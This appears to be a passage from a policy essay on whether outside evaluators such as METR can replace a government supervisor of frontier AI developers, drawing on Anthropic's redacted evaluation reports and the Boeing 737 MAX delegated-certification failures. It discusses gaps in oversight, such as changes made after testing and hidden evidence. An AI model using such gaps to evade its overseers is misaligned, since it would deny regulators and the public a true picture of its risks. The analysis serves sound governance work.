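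METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Using an index of benchmark scores, METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

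Readers can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different figure.

Redactions seem to have increased as evaluators gained more access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report. METR's later team saw far more information that a competitor would want.

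A House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic for the full report, and the company refused. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing material could accelerate other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He argued that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the report, but that it did not rule out showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

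Byrne has the better argument in principle, since delegated access is meant for this kind of material. But a committee of politicians with a small staff is not a specialist agency, and Anthropic could reasonably ask how it would store the report. Anthropic would have a much weaker reason to refuse a supervisor with secure systems and a legal duty of secrecy.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation regulators have gone further than any of these arrangements by letting manufacturers' own employees certify parts of their aircraft. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a false reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

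The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new design. It used to appoint individual engineers at manufacturers to do some of the checking and report to the FAA. Under a later system, Boeing chose the engineers and they reported to Boeing managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

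Delegation failed mainly because information did not reach the FAA. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that several Boeing employees with delegated authority knew about the test. It found no evidence that they had told the FAA.

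In 2016, Boeing also increased the maximum distance MCAS could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA officials did not know about this change. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA unit responsible for pilot training. The pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. The company had a strong reason to avoid extra training because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed time in a simulator. Among Boeing employees doing delegated work who responded to a 2016 internal survey, 39% reported undue pressure.

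Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer selects to do delegated work. Those employees can speak directly to FAA specialists, and a manager who interferes with them can be fined. Manufacturers must disclose how safety-critical systems work and report any later changes to those systems. Before the FAA delegates a decision about a critical design feature, it must itself review the assumptions about how pilots will react.

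After the reform, the employees still depended on Boeing. In 2024 an expert group created by the act found that Boeing could still retaliate against them under its new structure, for example through decisions about pay. A month before the group reported, a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. The FAA had taken back the job of issuing the final certificate for each new MAX in 2019, but this did not prevent the accident because its staff had not seen that the bolts were missing.

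METR's staff are in a better position than Boeing's engineers, because Anthropic doesn't set their pay or decide their promotions. But the problem with MCAS could easily recur. A developer might give a model new tools after an assessor has tested it, just as Boeing strengthened MCAS after the first safety analysis. An agency that relies on someone else's evaluation needs to hear about every such change.

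### Can outsiders replace a supervisor?

The case for relying on outside evaluators is that they have already done work that no public agency has done publicly. METR examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Brundage and colleagues also argue that, with private auditors, the public would not have to depend entirely on governments' expertise and speed.

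Outside evaluators can also criticize a company that gives them access. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, though partly because of later evidence, and expected Anthropic to revise the report. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

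In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and says that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

This goes too far, because having to answer published criticism is some check on a company. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. If METR became convinced that a threshold had been crossed and Anthropic disagreed, METR could publish its view, but it could not make the company hand over another document or delay a release. Its next invitation would also depend on the company it had criticised.

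Outside evaluators can therefore do much of a supervisor's testing but cannot replace the supervisor. They would be much more useful if developers had to send the supervisor every outside report, unredacted. The AI Office could probably request METR's unredacted report under Article 91 if it could connect the report to Anthropic's duties under the Act. Developers who had to share these reports might invite fewer evaluators or give them easier questions. A legal duty to admit evaluators, on terms the supervisor sets, would prevent this.

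### Decisions a government cannot contract out

The US Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 describes some functions as so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must perform them, but these normally don't include gathering information or giving advice. In *Meroni* (1958), the European Court of Justice similarly allowed an EU institution to delegate clearly defined executive tasks but not wide discretion.

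Under either rule, an outside team could run every test on a model and recommend keeping it off the market, but the agency would have to make the decision so that the company can appeal it and the public can hold someone responsible. Tests also cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. METR can estimate that AI progress has doubled in speed, but whether a company may continue at that speed without stronger safeguards is a political question. The government should also keep the power to compel evidence and impose fines, since a private evaluator may have clients or donors with an interest in the result.

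The agency also cannot choose evaluators or notice their mistakes without specialists of its own. These specialists need to know enough to ask an evaluator which version of the model it tested, what the company refused to show it, and what has changed since. They don't need to repeat every test themselves.
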